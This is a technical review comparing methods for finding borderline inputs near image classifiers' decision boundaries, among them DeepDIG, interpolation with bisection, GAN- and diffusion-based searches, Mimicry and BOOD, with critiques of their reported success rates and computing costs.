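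Karimi and colleagues' stage results show that α = 0.8 was large enough for almost all the images they tried, but anyone who reuses the method has to tune α again because that value may not suit other data or code. With α = 0.8 and the squared error summed over all pixels, raising f_t from 0.01 to 0.9 justifies a change of up to 1.9 in Euclidean distance, which is less than the distance of 2.83 between Goodfellow's 4 and 9. Many libraries instead average the squared error over the pixels, which makes the same α count 784 times as much for MNIST and 3,072 times as much for CIFAR-10.

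Thomas Walker wrote his own version of DeepDIG, tested it on simple data sets, and found it difficult to tune. Each autoencoder in his version has its own weight, and its behaviour was very sensitive to that weight. He wanted the weights as low as possible to keep the borderline examples near the originals, but if a weight was too low, the classifier's prediction didn't change and the later steps worked less well. With suitable weights, the method found points on the boundary between the classes.

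Walker found that the borderline examples bunched together when the weight was too large. A plausible reason is that when the reconstruction error contributes little to the loss, A1 can achieve a low loss by mapping every input to nearly the same output, as long as the classifier confidently assigns that output to the target class. Bunched examples cover only a small patch of the boundary, and a small patch can look flat even if the whole boundary is very crooked.

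Walker saw this effect in his own complexity score, which joins random pairs of borderline examples with straight lines and measures how much the directions of those lines differ. On simple data the score was higher for more complicated boundaries, as he intended, but when the examples bunched together it made the boundary look straighter. The score can also be high for a flat boundary if each input has three or more numbers. The boundary is then a plane or something larger, and directions within it can be at right angles, whereas with two numbers it is a line and all the directions along it agree. This weakness doesn't affect the finding that the examples bunched together.

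Karimi and colleagues' accuracy checks would not detect borderline examples bunching together. Suppose A1 turned every 1 into the same odd-looking 7, and A2 turned that image into a single 1. Accuracy would fall to 0.00 after A1 and return to 1.00 after A2, as it should, but bisection would return the same borderline example thousands of times. A simple check for bunching is whether the average distance between the borderline examples is much smaller than the average distance between the real images they came from.

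### Later users

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* lists DeepDIG among the methods for measuring how far inputs are from the boundary, and cites Karimi and colleagues for the view that interpolating between training examples is unlikely to measure that distance accurately. That criticism is fair, but DeepDIG may not measure the distance well either. A1's loss rewards small changes, but A1 also has to reproduce the image from a code, and any detail it loses there adds to the measured distance.

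Hill and colleagues' adaptation of DeepDIG bisects between an image and an altered copy of it. They made the copies with a standard attack, projected gradient descent, instead of autoencoders. The attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels to push the classifier towards a wrong answer, while keeping each pixel within a fixed limit of its original value. They tried limits from 0 to 1 on each image, kept the result of the smallest limit that worked, and dropped the image if none did. This avoids the problem with α because each image gets its own setting. An image near the boundary needs only a tiny change, and a distant one can be changed more without affecting the others.

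For each class of the image data sets, Hill and colleagues attacked 500 training images that the network assigned to that class, accepting a change to any other class. They also attacked 50 images from each of the other nine classes, aiming for the chosen class, which gave up to 950 pairs per class for bisection. Finding the boundary points for all ten classes took 34.5 minutes for MNIST on ordinary processors and 220 minutes for CIFAR-10 on a graphics processor. They warn that methods for finding boundary points trade off computing time against accuracy or sampling bias.

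Their changes also show that the easiest part of DeepDIG to reuse is bisecting between an image and an altered version of itself. This doesn't depend on autoencoders, and it needs no training when an attack supplies the altered version. Autoencoders pull the altered image towards images like those they trained on, which an attack doesn't do, although an attack with a small limit on the size of the change stays close to its starting image anyway.

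Unlike interpolation, both versions need a classifier with usable gradients, since A1 and A2 learn by passing the classifier's errors back through it. For models made of decision trees, Hill and colleagues used a different method.

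## The case for generative adversarial networks

DeepDIG's images probably lose colour partly because its autoencoders learn to minimise squared error. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns instead from a second network that tells real images from generated ones. A blurred or washed-out image is easy to tell from a real one, so training steers the GAN away from producing such images.

Researchers have used GANs in three ways to find inputs near a decision boundary. Some search the images that a trained generator can produce, some train a new generator to change a particular classifier's answer, and some interpolate between two images in the generator's latent space.

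### How a generator works

A GAN consists of two networks that learn together. The generator G takes a latent vector z, a short list of random numbers, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, give the standard training objective:

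average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random vectors z

Training adjusts D to raise this sum and G to lower it. If D gives every real image 0.9 and every generated image 0.2, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If G improves until D can do no better than giving every image 0.5, the sum falls to −1.39. After training, most users keep only G. A conditional GAN also takes a class label, so a user can ask for an image of a 3 or a 9.

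The latent space, which contains all the vectors z, usually has about 100 dimensions, far fewer than the images have pixels. Because the generator is continuous, nearby vectors produce similar images. A small change in z tends to alter something like the thickness of a stroke, not isolated pixels.

A generator G maps vectors to images, so starting a search from a particular real image requires first finding a vector that reproduces it, which is called inversion. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, train an inverter network I to find this vector. Its loss has two terms. The first, ‖G(I(x)) − x‖, is small if inverting a real image x and regenerating it gives approximately x. The second compares a random vector z with I(G(z)), and is small if generating an image from z and inverting it gives approximately z.

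The main argument for using a generator is that a search confined to its outputs should stay among realistic inputs. For example, suppose all real inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, and the generator turns an angle z into the point (cos z, sin z). The classifier's boundary is the horizontal line at height 0.5, and the search starts from the real input (1, 0). The closest boundary point is (1, 0.5), but it is off the circle, so it can't be a real input. A search over z moves along the circle instead and reaches the boundary at 30 degrees, the point (0.87, 0.5). Zhao and colleagues make the same point with a similar picture.

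Interpolation between real examples also leaves the circle. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is well inside it. The midpoint of their angles is 45 degrees, and the generator maps this to (0.71, 0.71), which is on the circle.

### Searching the latent space

Zhao and colleagues look for the smallest change to an image's latent vector that changes the classifier's answer. Their basic algorithm has four steps:

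1. Record the classifier's answer for the real image x, and use the inverter to get its latent vector z′.
2. Draw N random vectors whose distance from z′ is between r and r + Δr, starting with r = 0.
3. Generate an image from each vector and run the classifier on it.
4. If every image gets the original answer, increase r by Δr and return to step 2. Otherwise, return the image whose vector is closest to z′.

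For images they set N to 5,000 and Δr to 0.01, so reaching a distance of 1.61, the average they report for one of their classifiers, would take 161 rounds and 805,000 classifier evaluations. Another version is about four times faster because it starts with a wide range and narrows it each time it finds a change of class. Both versions need only the classifier's predictions, so they also work on random forests.

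The returned distance is an upper bound, because 5,000 random draws in 64 dimensions can miss closer vectors that change the class. The returned image also may not be a borderline example, since the search accepts any change of class, however confident the classifier is. Bisecting the latent line between z′ and the returned vector would find a borderline example, but Zhao and colleagues didn't do this.

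On MNIST, they tested a random forest with five trees (90.45% accuracy) and LeNet, a small convolutional network (98.71%). Many of the changes were easy to interpret. For example, LeNet classified a 5 as a 3 after its vertical stroke was dimmed. They also trained a GAN on 126,227 photographs of churches and as many of towers, and attacked a network that separated them with 71.3% accuracy. To turn a "church" into a "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or changed a tree into a tower. In the last case the image does contain a tower, so the new classification is not clearly a mistake.

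The method also works on text, where two examples can't be mixed in proportion as images can. Zhao and colleagues trained a generator on English sentences and used it to test classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the premise was that a man in shorts is grilling, and the classifiers correctly judged that "The man is walking his dog" contradicts it. After the search changed this to "The person is walking a dog", one classifier answered that the sentence followed from the premise. They also searched for failures in Google Translate as of October 2017. When the search changed a sentence about people eating in a dim restaurant to one about people eating in a living room, the German translation left out the verb "eating".

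In a pilot study, people judged changed versions of 20 MNIST digits, with 13 responses per question. They said 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% for LeNet. In 87% of comparisons, they found the random forest's image closer to the original. They also compared the LeNet images, which were made by latent-space changes, with images from a standard one-step attack that adds noise to the pixels, and judged the LeNet images more natural 78% of the time. The study is small, and people weren't asked which digit they saw, so it doesn't measure label preservation.

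The search had to move farther to change LeNet's prediction (1.61 on average) than the random forest's (1.24), and across 80 classifiers the distance rose with accuracy. Zhao and colleagues propose using the distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. A simple explanation is that a perfect classifier's prediction changes only when what the image shows changes. They concede that when the changes are large, some images look as if they belong to another class. Against an accurate classifier, the search may therefore find inputs that are ambiguous to people too, which are useful for boundary testing but are not adversarial examples.

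Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, skip inversion and start from random latent vectors. They use a conditional GAN and an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of vectors and improves it over 400 generations. In each generation, the algorithm picks vectors that score well, swaps sections between them and adds random noise to some of their numbers. The more successful of their two scores is

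(1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − p_k),

where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and p_k is its probability for the class that the generator was asked to draw. The score rewards both a tie and a wrong answer, with an odd result. For an image generated as a 3, it works out as follows:

| Classifier's probabilities | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 gets 1.0 | 0 |
| 9 gets 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 and 9 get 0.5 each | 1.5 |
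| 5 and 9 get 0.5 each | 2 |

A tie between two wrong classes gets the best possible score, so a tester who wants the boundary between 3 and 9 would need a different score.

With this score, the classifier misclassified 35% of the 1.5 million digits that the search generated and 75% of the images generated for CIFAR-10. With the other score, which only rewards a low top probability, it misclassified 24% and 58%. These percentages are shares of all the images generated during the searches, so they do not measure how often a search reached an intended boundary.

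Many of the images were also far from a tie between two classes. The classifier gave 22,976 of the 108,399 misclassified 3s a probability above 0.9 of being in a wrong class. By contrast, 33,265 of the 1.5 million digits (about 2%) were classified correctly but had their top two probabilities within 0.1 of each other.

The evolutionary search found 28% more misclassified digits and 36% more misclassified CIFAR-10 images than a simpler local search with the same number of evaluations. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the images correctly, but they report no study that tested this, so some of the 75% may be poor images rather than errors by the classifier.

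### Training the generator against the classifier

AdvGAN uses the classifier to train its generator, so altering an image takes only one pass through the generator, as with Baluja and Fischer's networks. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) describes AdvGAN's generator as taking a real image x and outputting a change G(x), which is added to x. The loss has three parts: a discriminator term that keeps x + G(x) realistic, a term that penalises changes above a set size, and a term that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer.

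AdvGAN's loss resembles that of DeepDIG's first autoencoder, which also combines closeness to the original with the classifier's output, but AdvGAN's main addition is a discriminator. In AdvGAN++, the successor proposed by Mangla and colleagues, the generator takes the classifier's internal features of x and random noise, and produces the whole altered image directly.

AdvGAN changed the classifier's answer for 97.9% of MNIST digits and for 94.7% and 99.3% of CIFAR-10 images on two networks. AdvGAN++ reached 98.4%, 97.2% and 99.9% on the same three tests. Mangla and colleagues also tested the images on copies of the networks trained to resist attacks. The rates fell to between 13% and 29% for AdvGAN and between 20% and 43% for AdvGAN++.

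Neither method is trained to produce a tie between classes. The loss of AdvGAN++ includes the classifier's probability for the true class, which training keeps pushing towards 0 even after the predicted class has changed. As with DeepDIG's autoencoders, finding the boundary would require a further bisection between the original and the altered image.

High success rates mean less if the classifier is trained alongside the generator. Shukla and Banerjee's *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (2023) attacks the GAN's own discriminator, which is trained to give generated images the target label. The average success rates of 93% on MNIST and 86% on CIFAR-10 therefore partly measure how well that training worked, and provide little evidence about attacks on a separately trained classifier.

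Sun and colleagues designed their Boundary Conditional GAN to generate images near the boundary. They start with a trained classifier and keep it fixed while they train a conditional GAN with an extra loss term. This term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's probabilities for a generated image, P, and the uniform distribution, U, in which all classes are equally probable. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is 0 if they are identical. With two classes, U gives each a probability of 0.5, which is a tie. Sun and colleagues illustrate the method on a two-class problem, where the generated points gather near the boundary.

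With ten classes, U gives each class 0.1, so a tie between two classes is no longer the target. The size of the penalty depends on the order of the two distributions, because KL divergence is not symmetric:

KL(P ‖ U) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / 0.1)

KL(U ‖ P) = Σ 0.1 log(0.1 / pᵢ)

The wording in Sun and colleagues' introduction suggests the first version, but their equation is the second. The penalties for four possible outputs are:

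| Classifier's probabilities, ten classes | KL(P ‖ U) | KL(U ‖ P) |
|---|---|---|
| One class 0.99, the other nine share 0.01 | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| Two classes 0.495 each, the other eight share 0.01 | 1.54 | 3.19 |
| Two classes exactly 0.5 each, the others 0 | 1.61 (log 5) | infinite |
| All ten classes 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions penalise confusion among all ten classes less than a tie between two. The difference is larger in the published version, because most of its penalty comes from the classes with tiny probabilities. Moving from a confident answer to a near tie lowers the penalty by only 0.63, whereas moving from the near tie to full confusion lowers it by 3.19. The rest of the GAN's loss pulls each image towards the class the generator was asked to draw, so the outputs are a compromise. But when there are many classes, this is a poor way to find the boundary between two particular ones.

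Sun and colleagues use the generated images to strengthen the classifier. They label each image with the class that the generator was asked to draw, add the images to the training data and continue training the classifier. On CIFAR-10, they compared the result with other defences under projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

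| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Trained on PGD examples | 76.2% | 38.9% | 34.4% |
| Defensive distillation | 84.9% | 75.1% | 0.0% |
| Boundary Conditional GAN | 80.9% | 80.2% | 80.7% |

These results are suspiciously good. The attacks almost destroyed the original classifier's accuracy but lowered the new classifier's by less than a percentage point. On FashionMNIST, the new classifier's accuracy was even slightly higher under the Carlini–Wagner attack (85.9%, on a test of 1,000 images) than without an attack (85.4%).

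One possible explanation is gradient masking, where training leaves a classifier's mistakes in place but makes its gradients useless for finding them. In the distillation row, accuracy is 75.1% under one attack and zero under the other, so testing with a single attack can be misleading. Sun and colleagues discuss masking as a weakness of other defences, but they report only attacks that follow the classifier's gradients, so their tests can't rule out masking in their own defence.

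### Interpolating inside the generator

Mimicry, the tool by Weißl and colleagues, blends two images inside a StyleGAN, a type of GAN that gives finer control over the output. A StyleGAN first turns the random vector and the class label into a second latent vector, w, which has a separate part for each layer of the generator. In the version Weißl and colleagues describe, the first three parts mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour.

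The search works as follows:

1. Generate an image of the source class from a vector w₀, and draw again if the classifier gives it another class.
2. Find the classifier's second most probable class for this image, and draw a vector w_g for that class.
3. Mix the two vectors layer by layer, w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g, with a separate weight κ for each layer.
4. Generate an image from w′, run the classifier on it, and use the result to choose better weights.

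For example, if the source is a blue car and the target is a white truck, taking only the colour layers from the truck should give something like a white car, and taking only the shape layers should give something like a blue truck. A blend of the two photographs would show both vehicles at once.

The mixing formula is the same as in interpolation between real examples, but it applies to latent vectors instead of pixels. If every layer has the same weight, the mixtures lie on a straight line from w_g to w₀, and if the classifier gives the two end images different classes, bisection would find a change of class between them, as it does between real examples. Giving each layer its own weight lets the search choose from many more mixtures. With eight layers, the mixtures fill an eight-dimensional box with w₀ and w_g at opposite corners. The box has no single line to bisect, so Mimicry uses an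 evolutionary optimiser, limited to 15,000 classifier evaluations per image.

The optimiser minimises the gap between the source probability p_s and the target probability p_t, divided by their sum:

|p_s − p_t| / (p_s + p_t)

Two classes with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.46 get a score of 0.021, while probabilities of 0.28 and 0.26 get 0.037, so the search is biased toward pairs that leave little probability for other classes. This doesn't apply to exact ties, which score 0 even if a third class has a probability of 0.6.

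A second objective rewards weights that differ from those the optimiser has already tried. Weißl and colleagues found that with this objective, the weights moved towards the extremes, so Mimicry mostly swapped whole layers instead of blending them. Without it, the weights were more evenly spread.

Mimicry lets the target class change during the search if another class becomes the closer rival. The search can then reach a nearer boundary, but the user has less control than with DeepDIG. In tests against two older tools, Mimicry's outputs were generally closer to a tie, but it took more than a minute per image.

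### Diffusion models as generators

Newer methods replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image appears. A text prompt can steer each step. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue in *NatADiff* that altering a GAN's path from latent vector to image has no theoretical justification and often degrades the image. The theory behind diffusion models allows an extra adjustment at each step.

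An obvious way to push a generated image across the decision boundary is to follow the classifier's gradient towards a wrong class. Collins and colleagues report that this tends to produce an image almost identical to the one the generator would have made without the push, with a tiny change that fools the classifier. So even with a realistic generator, the class can change without a visible, meaningful change in the image.

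To deal with this, NatADiff averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image before computing the gradient, which weakens tiny changes that depend on exact pixel positions. It also steers the image with a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger" for a burger that the classifier should call a banana.

Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per experiment for ImageNet, a task with 1,000 classes, and tested them on nine classifiers. NatADiff used gradients from one of these, ResNet-50, and a target class similar to the true one. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.3% of the resulting images, and the average error rate across all nine classifiers was 68.2%. The average was 45.7% for guidance by the classifier's gradient alone and 17.6% for PGD. NatADiff took about 103 seconds to generate each image.

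The high average suggests that NatADiff relies on features that many classifiers share. But some of these errors may not be real, because a prompt that names two objects can produce a picture containing both, and Collins and colleagues count any answer other than the intended true class as a success. They acknowledge that visible flaws in the images inflated the success rate for one large classifier. NatADiff's "boundary" is the overlap between two classes as the diffusion model represents them. The method aims for a wrong answer rather than a tie between classes, so its outputs are not necessarily borderline.

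In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) use boundary images to train a detector for unknown kinds of object. They train an image encoder whose features a diffusion model can turn back into pictures, and a classifier that works on those features. For each training image, they count how many small gradient steps its features need before the classifier's answer changes, and keep the 5% that need the fewest. They push these features across the boundary and two steps further, then use the diffusion model to generate 100,000 pictures that serve as examples of unknown objects.

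The table shows how often a detector wrongly accepts an unknown image as known when it is set to accept 95% of the known ones. Lower is better:

| Source of artificial unknown images | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (uses the classifier's top probability) | 80.2% | 48.1% |
| An earlier GAN method | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| DreamOOD (diffusion, from unlikely regions of feature space) | 40.3% | 38.8% |
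| BOOD | 10.7% | 35.4% |

The GAN in the table comes from Kimin Lee and colleagues, and it did worse than using no artificial images. Sun and colleagues borrowed its generator loss for the Boundary Conditional GAN. BOOD's gain over DreamOOD was large on CIFAR-100 and small on ImageNet-100. Starting near the boundary mattered: on CIFAR-100, the error rate rose to 44.3% when Liao and colleagues pushed randomly chosen features across it instead.

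BOOD finds the boundary in feature space and doesn't run the finished pictures back through the classifier. The detection results therefore show that the pictures are useful for training, but not that they are on the boundary. Liao and colleagues also warn that the classifier may misjudge unfamiliar features and so misplace the point where they cross the boundary.

### What a generator leaves out

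A generator can miss parts of the data. If it never produces a 7 with a crossbar, no search of its latent space will find the boundary near crossed 7s, and the output won't show that anything is missing. Zhao and colleagues say that GAN training is brittle, that they had to balance the sizes of their networks carefully to avoid collapse, and that researchers doubt whether GANs learn the full distribution of the data. They answer that better generators can replace current ones, and the diffusion methods do this. A better generator would miss less of the data, but the search would still be limited to images the generator can produce.

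Inversion is also inexact. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, note that good inversions take more effort for high-resolution images. Inversion errors can produce false results in Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, which compares the classifier's answer for each generated image with its answer for the original x, not for the reconstruction G(z′). If the reconstruction already gets a different class, the first round will probably return an "adversarial example" at a distance below 0.01, although the search has changed almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting the inverter's vector further improved their results. Mimicry and the evolutionary search avoid the problem by starting from generated images, but this means they can't examine a particular real input.

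A search of a smooth latent space may also miss the classifier's worst errors. The MNIST generator of Zhao and colleagues turns 64 latent numbers into a 784-pixel image, so small changes to those numbers can move the image in at most 64 of 784 independent directions. If the boundary near the image is flat and the shortest path to it points in a random direction, a search limited to those 64 directions has to travel about √(784/64) = 3.5 times as far to reach it. A classifier can therefore look robust in latent space even though a tiny change to the pixels fools it.

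Buzhinsky and colleagues tested five classifiers on each of three image tasks, including some trained to resist pixel attacks. Classifiers that were more robust to changes in the generator's latent space tended to be more accurate on ordinary images, but not more robust to pixel attacks. The researchers also used gradients to search the latent space and found less visible changes than earlier work had reported, which suggests that random sampling can overestimate the distance to the boundary even within the generator's own images. Searching the latent space can leave out pixel-level errors, which matters for measuring security but may not matter to a tester who wants recognisable inputs.

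## Whether each method reaches the intended boundary, and at what cost

A method's success rate is the share of attempted searches that return a borderline example for the intended pair of classes. Karimi and colleagues measured it for DeepDIG and two forms of interpolation, and Weißl and colleagues ran a related test comparing Mimicry with two other testing tools.

### DeepDIG against interpolation

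Every method in Karimi and colleagues' test ended with the same bisection, which stopped when the two classes' probabilities differed by less than 0.0001. The methods differed only in the pair of points they bisected between. DeepDIG used its two altered versions of one image. One baseline used random pairs of real images from the two classes, and the other used real images from the two classes that were close together in the network's internal features.

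| Data and network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.66% | 79.33% | 86.48% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.19% | 48.48% | 22.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.60% | 12.06% | 13.62% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogleNet | 73.65% | 13.96% | 38.47% |

On FashionMNIST, DeepDIG succeeded in more than 93% of searches for both networks, and neither baseline got above 34%.

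Interpolation's success rate depends heavily on the network. With random pairs drawn from the same collection of MNIST digits, it was 79% for one network and 48% for the other. Pairing images by their features helped with the convolutional MNIST network and GoogleNet, made little difference with ResNet, and more than halved the rate with the fully connected network. One possible reason is that images are blended pixel by pixel, so the blends between two images with similar features can still get some unrelated class. Many images may also share the same nearest partner, so one badly placed partner would spoil many searches.

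The table probably overstates DeepDIG's success rate a little, because it counts only the searches that reached the bisection. If A1 turns a cat into something the classifier calls a frog when the target is dog, there is no line from cat to dog to bisect, and the attempt doesn't count as a failure. Correctly classified real images always reach the bisection. Still, for DeepDIG to lose its lead over the better baseline, 81% of its images would have to drop out before the bisection for ResNet and 48% for GoogleNet, but only 12% for the convolutional MNIST network.

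### Third classes on the line

The failures all occur because the search stops when the classifier assigns a midpoint to a third class. This can't happen in Guan and Loew's experiments, which have only two classes.

In the toy classifier from the first section, with scores u for class A, −u for B and v for C, the choice of partner determines whether the search succeeds. If the input (2, 1), in A, is paired with (−2, 1), in B, their midpoint is (0, 1), where C has the highest score, so the search fails at its first step. If the same input is paired with (−2, −2), also in B, the midpoint is (0, −0.5), where A and B tie at probability 0.38 each and C has 0.23, so the search succeeds.

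Ignoring third classes and bisecting on the sign of f_s − f_t would always lead to a point where f_s = f_t, but that point can lie inside a third class's region. The search converges because the difference is positive at the source end, negative at the target end, and continuous in between. On the line that failed, A and B are tied at 0.21 at the first midpoint, but C has 0.58 there, so the point is not on the pairwise boundary. Accepting such points would raise every method's reported success rate to 100%.

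The sign rule finds the boundary on some lines where DeepDIG's rule fails. Suppose the predicted class along a line is s up to λ = 0.4, t from 0.4 to 0.45, a third class from 0.45 to 0.55, and t again after that. The line crosses the boundary between s and t at 0.4, but DeepDIG's rule fails at the midpoint, 0.5, because the predicted class there is neither s nor t. If t is more probable than s at the midpoint, the sign rule keeps the first half of the line and finds the crossing at 0.4.

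A search can fail because the line never changes directly from s to t, or because the stopping rule missed a place where it does. In the toy classifier, the first is always the cause. Its scores are linear, so each class's region is convex, and a straight line can enter each region only once. If a line starts in A, passes through C and ends in B, then C lies between A and B, so the line never changes directly from A to B.

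Real networks have more complicated regions, but the stopping rule can be at fault only if the predicted class changes at least three times along the line, as in the example above. Such lines seem to be uncommon. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary plotted their ship-and-plane network's output along lines between images, and most lines between the two classes crossed the boundary once. Of the lines joining two correctly classified ships, 89% never left the ship region. Their network had two classes and compressed inputs, so this is only indirect evidence about ten-class networks.

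With random pairs on ResNet, 12.06% of searches succeeded. For a better search along the same lines to match DeepDIG's 70.60%, two-thirds of the failed lines would need to contain a direct crossing that bisection missed. For random pairs on the fully connected MNIST network, 98% would need to. If the true share were 11%, the proportion of ship lines that left their region, a perfect search would raise the ResNet rate only to about 22%. DeepDIG uses the same stopping rule, so a better search might also turn some of its failures into successes. Most of the gap therefore comes from the lines between real images, and a smaller part comes from the stopping rule.

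These lines still cross the edge of the source class's region, which is enough for researchers like Guan and Loew, who want many points anywhere on the boundary near the data. Yang and colleagues define a boundary point by the gap between the two highest scores, whichever classes they belong to, so they don't need to count reaching a third class as a failure.

When interpolation fails, a tester can also try another pair of examples. At a success rate of 12.06%, finding each borderline example takes about eight pairs on average, if every pair has the same chance. But some classes may share no boundary near the data, in which case retrying won't help, and an average success rate can hide this. For example, Weißl and colleagues suggest that the region of 7s probably borders those of 1s and 5s but not that of 8s.

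### What the probability gap measures

Karimi and colleagues also report the gap between the two probabilities in the borderline examples that each method returns. The gap averages about 0.000044, but this average isn't useful for comparing the methods, because they share a bisection step that stops only when the gap is below 0.0001. If the final gaps were spread evenly between 0 and that threshold, they would average 0.00005 for any method. The average also leaves out the failed searches, which is where the methods differ.

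A few of the reported averages are near 0.0004, four times the threshold. A search that follows the published rule can't return even one gap that large. Either a misplaced decimal point or a step limit that the published rule doesn't mention would explain these entries.

### Mimicry against Sinvad and DeepJanus

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with two older tools on five image collections. Sinvad searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, which is trained so that random codes decode to plausible images. DeepJanus turns an image into a drawing made of curves and moves their control points. It needs a suitable drawing model, which exists for digits and clothing but not for photographs, so the researchers left it out of the tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each tool had to produce ten borderline examples per class, or 100 per collection,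 with up to 15,000 classifier predictions for each.

Their main measure is boundary distance. It treats the classifier's probabilities as a point and takes the Euclidean distance to the ideal tie, in which the source and target classes get 0.5 each and all others get 0. Some three-class examples show how it behaves:

| Source | Target | Third class | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
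| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Unlike the probability gap, this measure penalises a tie when a third class has a higher probability, and scores it slightly worse than a confident answer for the source class. It also penalises the tie at 0.40, even though that tie is on the boundary.

Mimicry's outputs had lower boundary distances than both rivals' in most tests. On MNIST, its lead over Sinvad could easily be chance (p = 0.28). In the other seven comparisons the largest p-value was 0.005, and its lead over Sinvad was widest on CIFAR-10. The measure favors Mimicry, because Mimicry searches for a small gap between the same two classes that boundary distance compares, while its rivals don't aim at a chosen pair.

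The escape ratio is the share of outputs for which the source class is no longer among the classifier's top two. An output that has escaped is no use for testing the edge of the source class:

| Image collection | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | not tested |
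| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | not tested |

Mimicry preserves the source class far better than Sinvad as the images get more complex. Sinvad's weaker results may be partly due to its stopping rule. When its search stalls, it makes smaller and smaller changes and then stops, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it stopped as early as the rule allowed.

A low escape ratio is easier to achieve than a high success rate by DeepDIG's definition. An output with probabilities of 0.90 for the source class and 0.05 for another class has not escaped, even though it is far from a tie. The ratio also doesn't measure whether outputs reach the original target class, which Mimicry may change during the search. A ratio of 0 on CIFAR-10 means that all 100 outputs stayed connected to their source class, but it doesn't show how many reached the original target.

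There appears to be no published test of DeepDIG against a GAN-based method. Karimi and colleagues compared DeepDIG only with interpolation, and Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry only with Sinvad and DeepJanus. Both groups used MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, but their results can't be compared directly because they used different classifiers and measures. A fair test would use one classifier, fix both classes in advance for every search, and count any output that the classifier assigns to a third class as a failure.

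Merabishvili and colleagues also search a StyleGAN, but they use bisection where Mimicry uses an evolutionary optimiser. They pick a rival class from the classifier's probabilities, mix the latent vectors of the source and the rival with a single weight, and bisect to find the smallest weight at which the prediction changes. They accept a change to any class, so the resulting image may have crossed into a class other than the chosen rival. They also reject images that have changed too much from the source.

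### What each method costs

Interpolation needs no training and takes about eight classifier evaluations per point at Guan and Loew's precision, or roughly 15 at DeepDIG's finer tolerance. Even at the lowest success rate that Karimi and colleagues report for random pairs, the finer search requires at most about 125 evaluations per borderline example, and probably fewer, because failed searches stop early.

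For a ten-class problem, DeepDIG trains 180 autoencoders for 5,000 steps each, or 900,000 steps in total. The number of autoencoders grows with the square of the number of classes, so all 1,000 ImageNet classes would need almost two million. Berk, Jaszewski and colleagues (2022) propose a more scalable version in *U-DEEPDIG*.

Tuning the weight that Thomas Walker found hard to set adds more training, because the autoencoders must be retrained for each new value. With ten classes, trying five values for every pair of classes would mean training 900 autoencoders.

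The training is easier to justify for someone who wants many points. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the 90 runs could start from 450,000 images in total. At ResNet's success rate, and if every image reached the bisection, they would return about 318,000 borderline examples, with fewer than three training steps for each. Two autoencoders and 10,000 steps are a lot of training for someone who wants only a handful of examples between cats and dogs.

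Mimicry takes more computing time per example. When it used all 15,000 predictions allowed, each candidate took 77 to 81 seconds on the four small-image datasets and 413 seconds on ImageNet, where the generator has 158 million parameters instead of about 20 million. Run one at a time, the 100 CIFAR-10 candidates would take a little over two hours and the 100 ImageNet candidates about eleven and a half. Producing 318,000 examples at the CIFAR-10 speed would take about 300 days.

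Sinvad took only 3 to 8 seconds per candidate, partly because it stops early. DeepJanus took 4 seconds on MNIST and 105 on SVHN, with a standard deviation of 258, because some images lack the curves it needs to make its changes.

These times exclude training the generators. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, independently timed Sinvad at 58 seconds per image on MNIST, 87 on CIFAR-10 and 540 on ImageNet. That is 17 to 70 times slower than in Weißl and colleagues' test, which used ready-made autoencoders. Mzoughi and colleagues attribute the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 mainly to training the autoencoder, and they averaged over only ten starting images. Ten minutes of training adds a minute per image when spread over ten images, but only 0.6 seconds over 1,000. Training time spread over few images probably also explains why AdvGAN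 took 16 seconds per MNIST image in their tests, even though it alters an image in a single pass.

Their results also show that a high rate of wrong answers can mean little. The ImageNet classifier failed on 100% of Sinvad's outputs, but those outputs included black images. AdvGAN's rate fell from 99% on MNIST to 32% on ImageNet.

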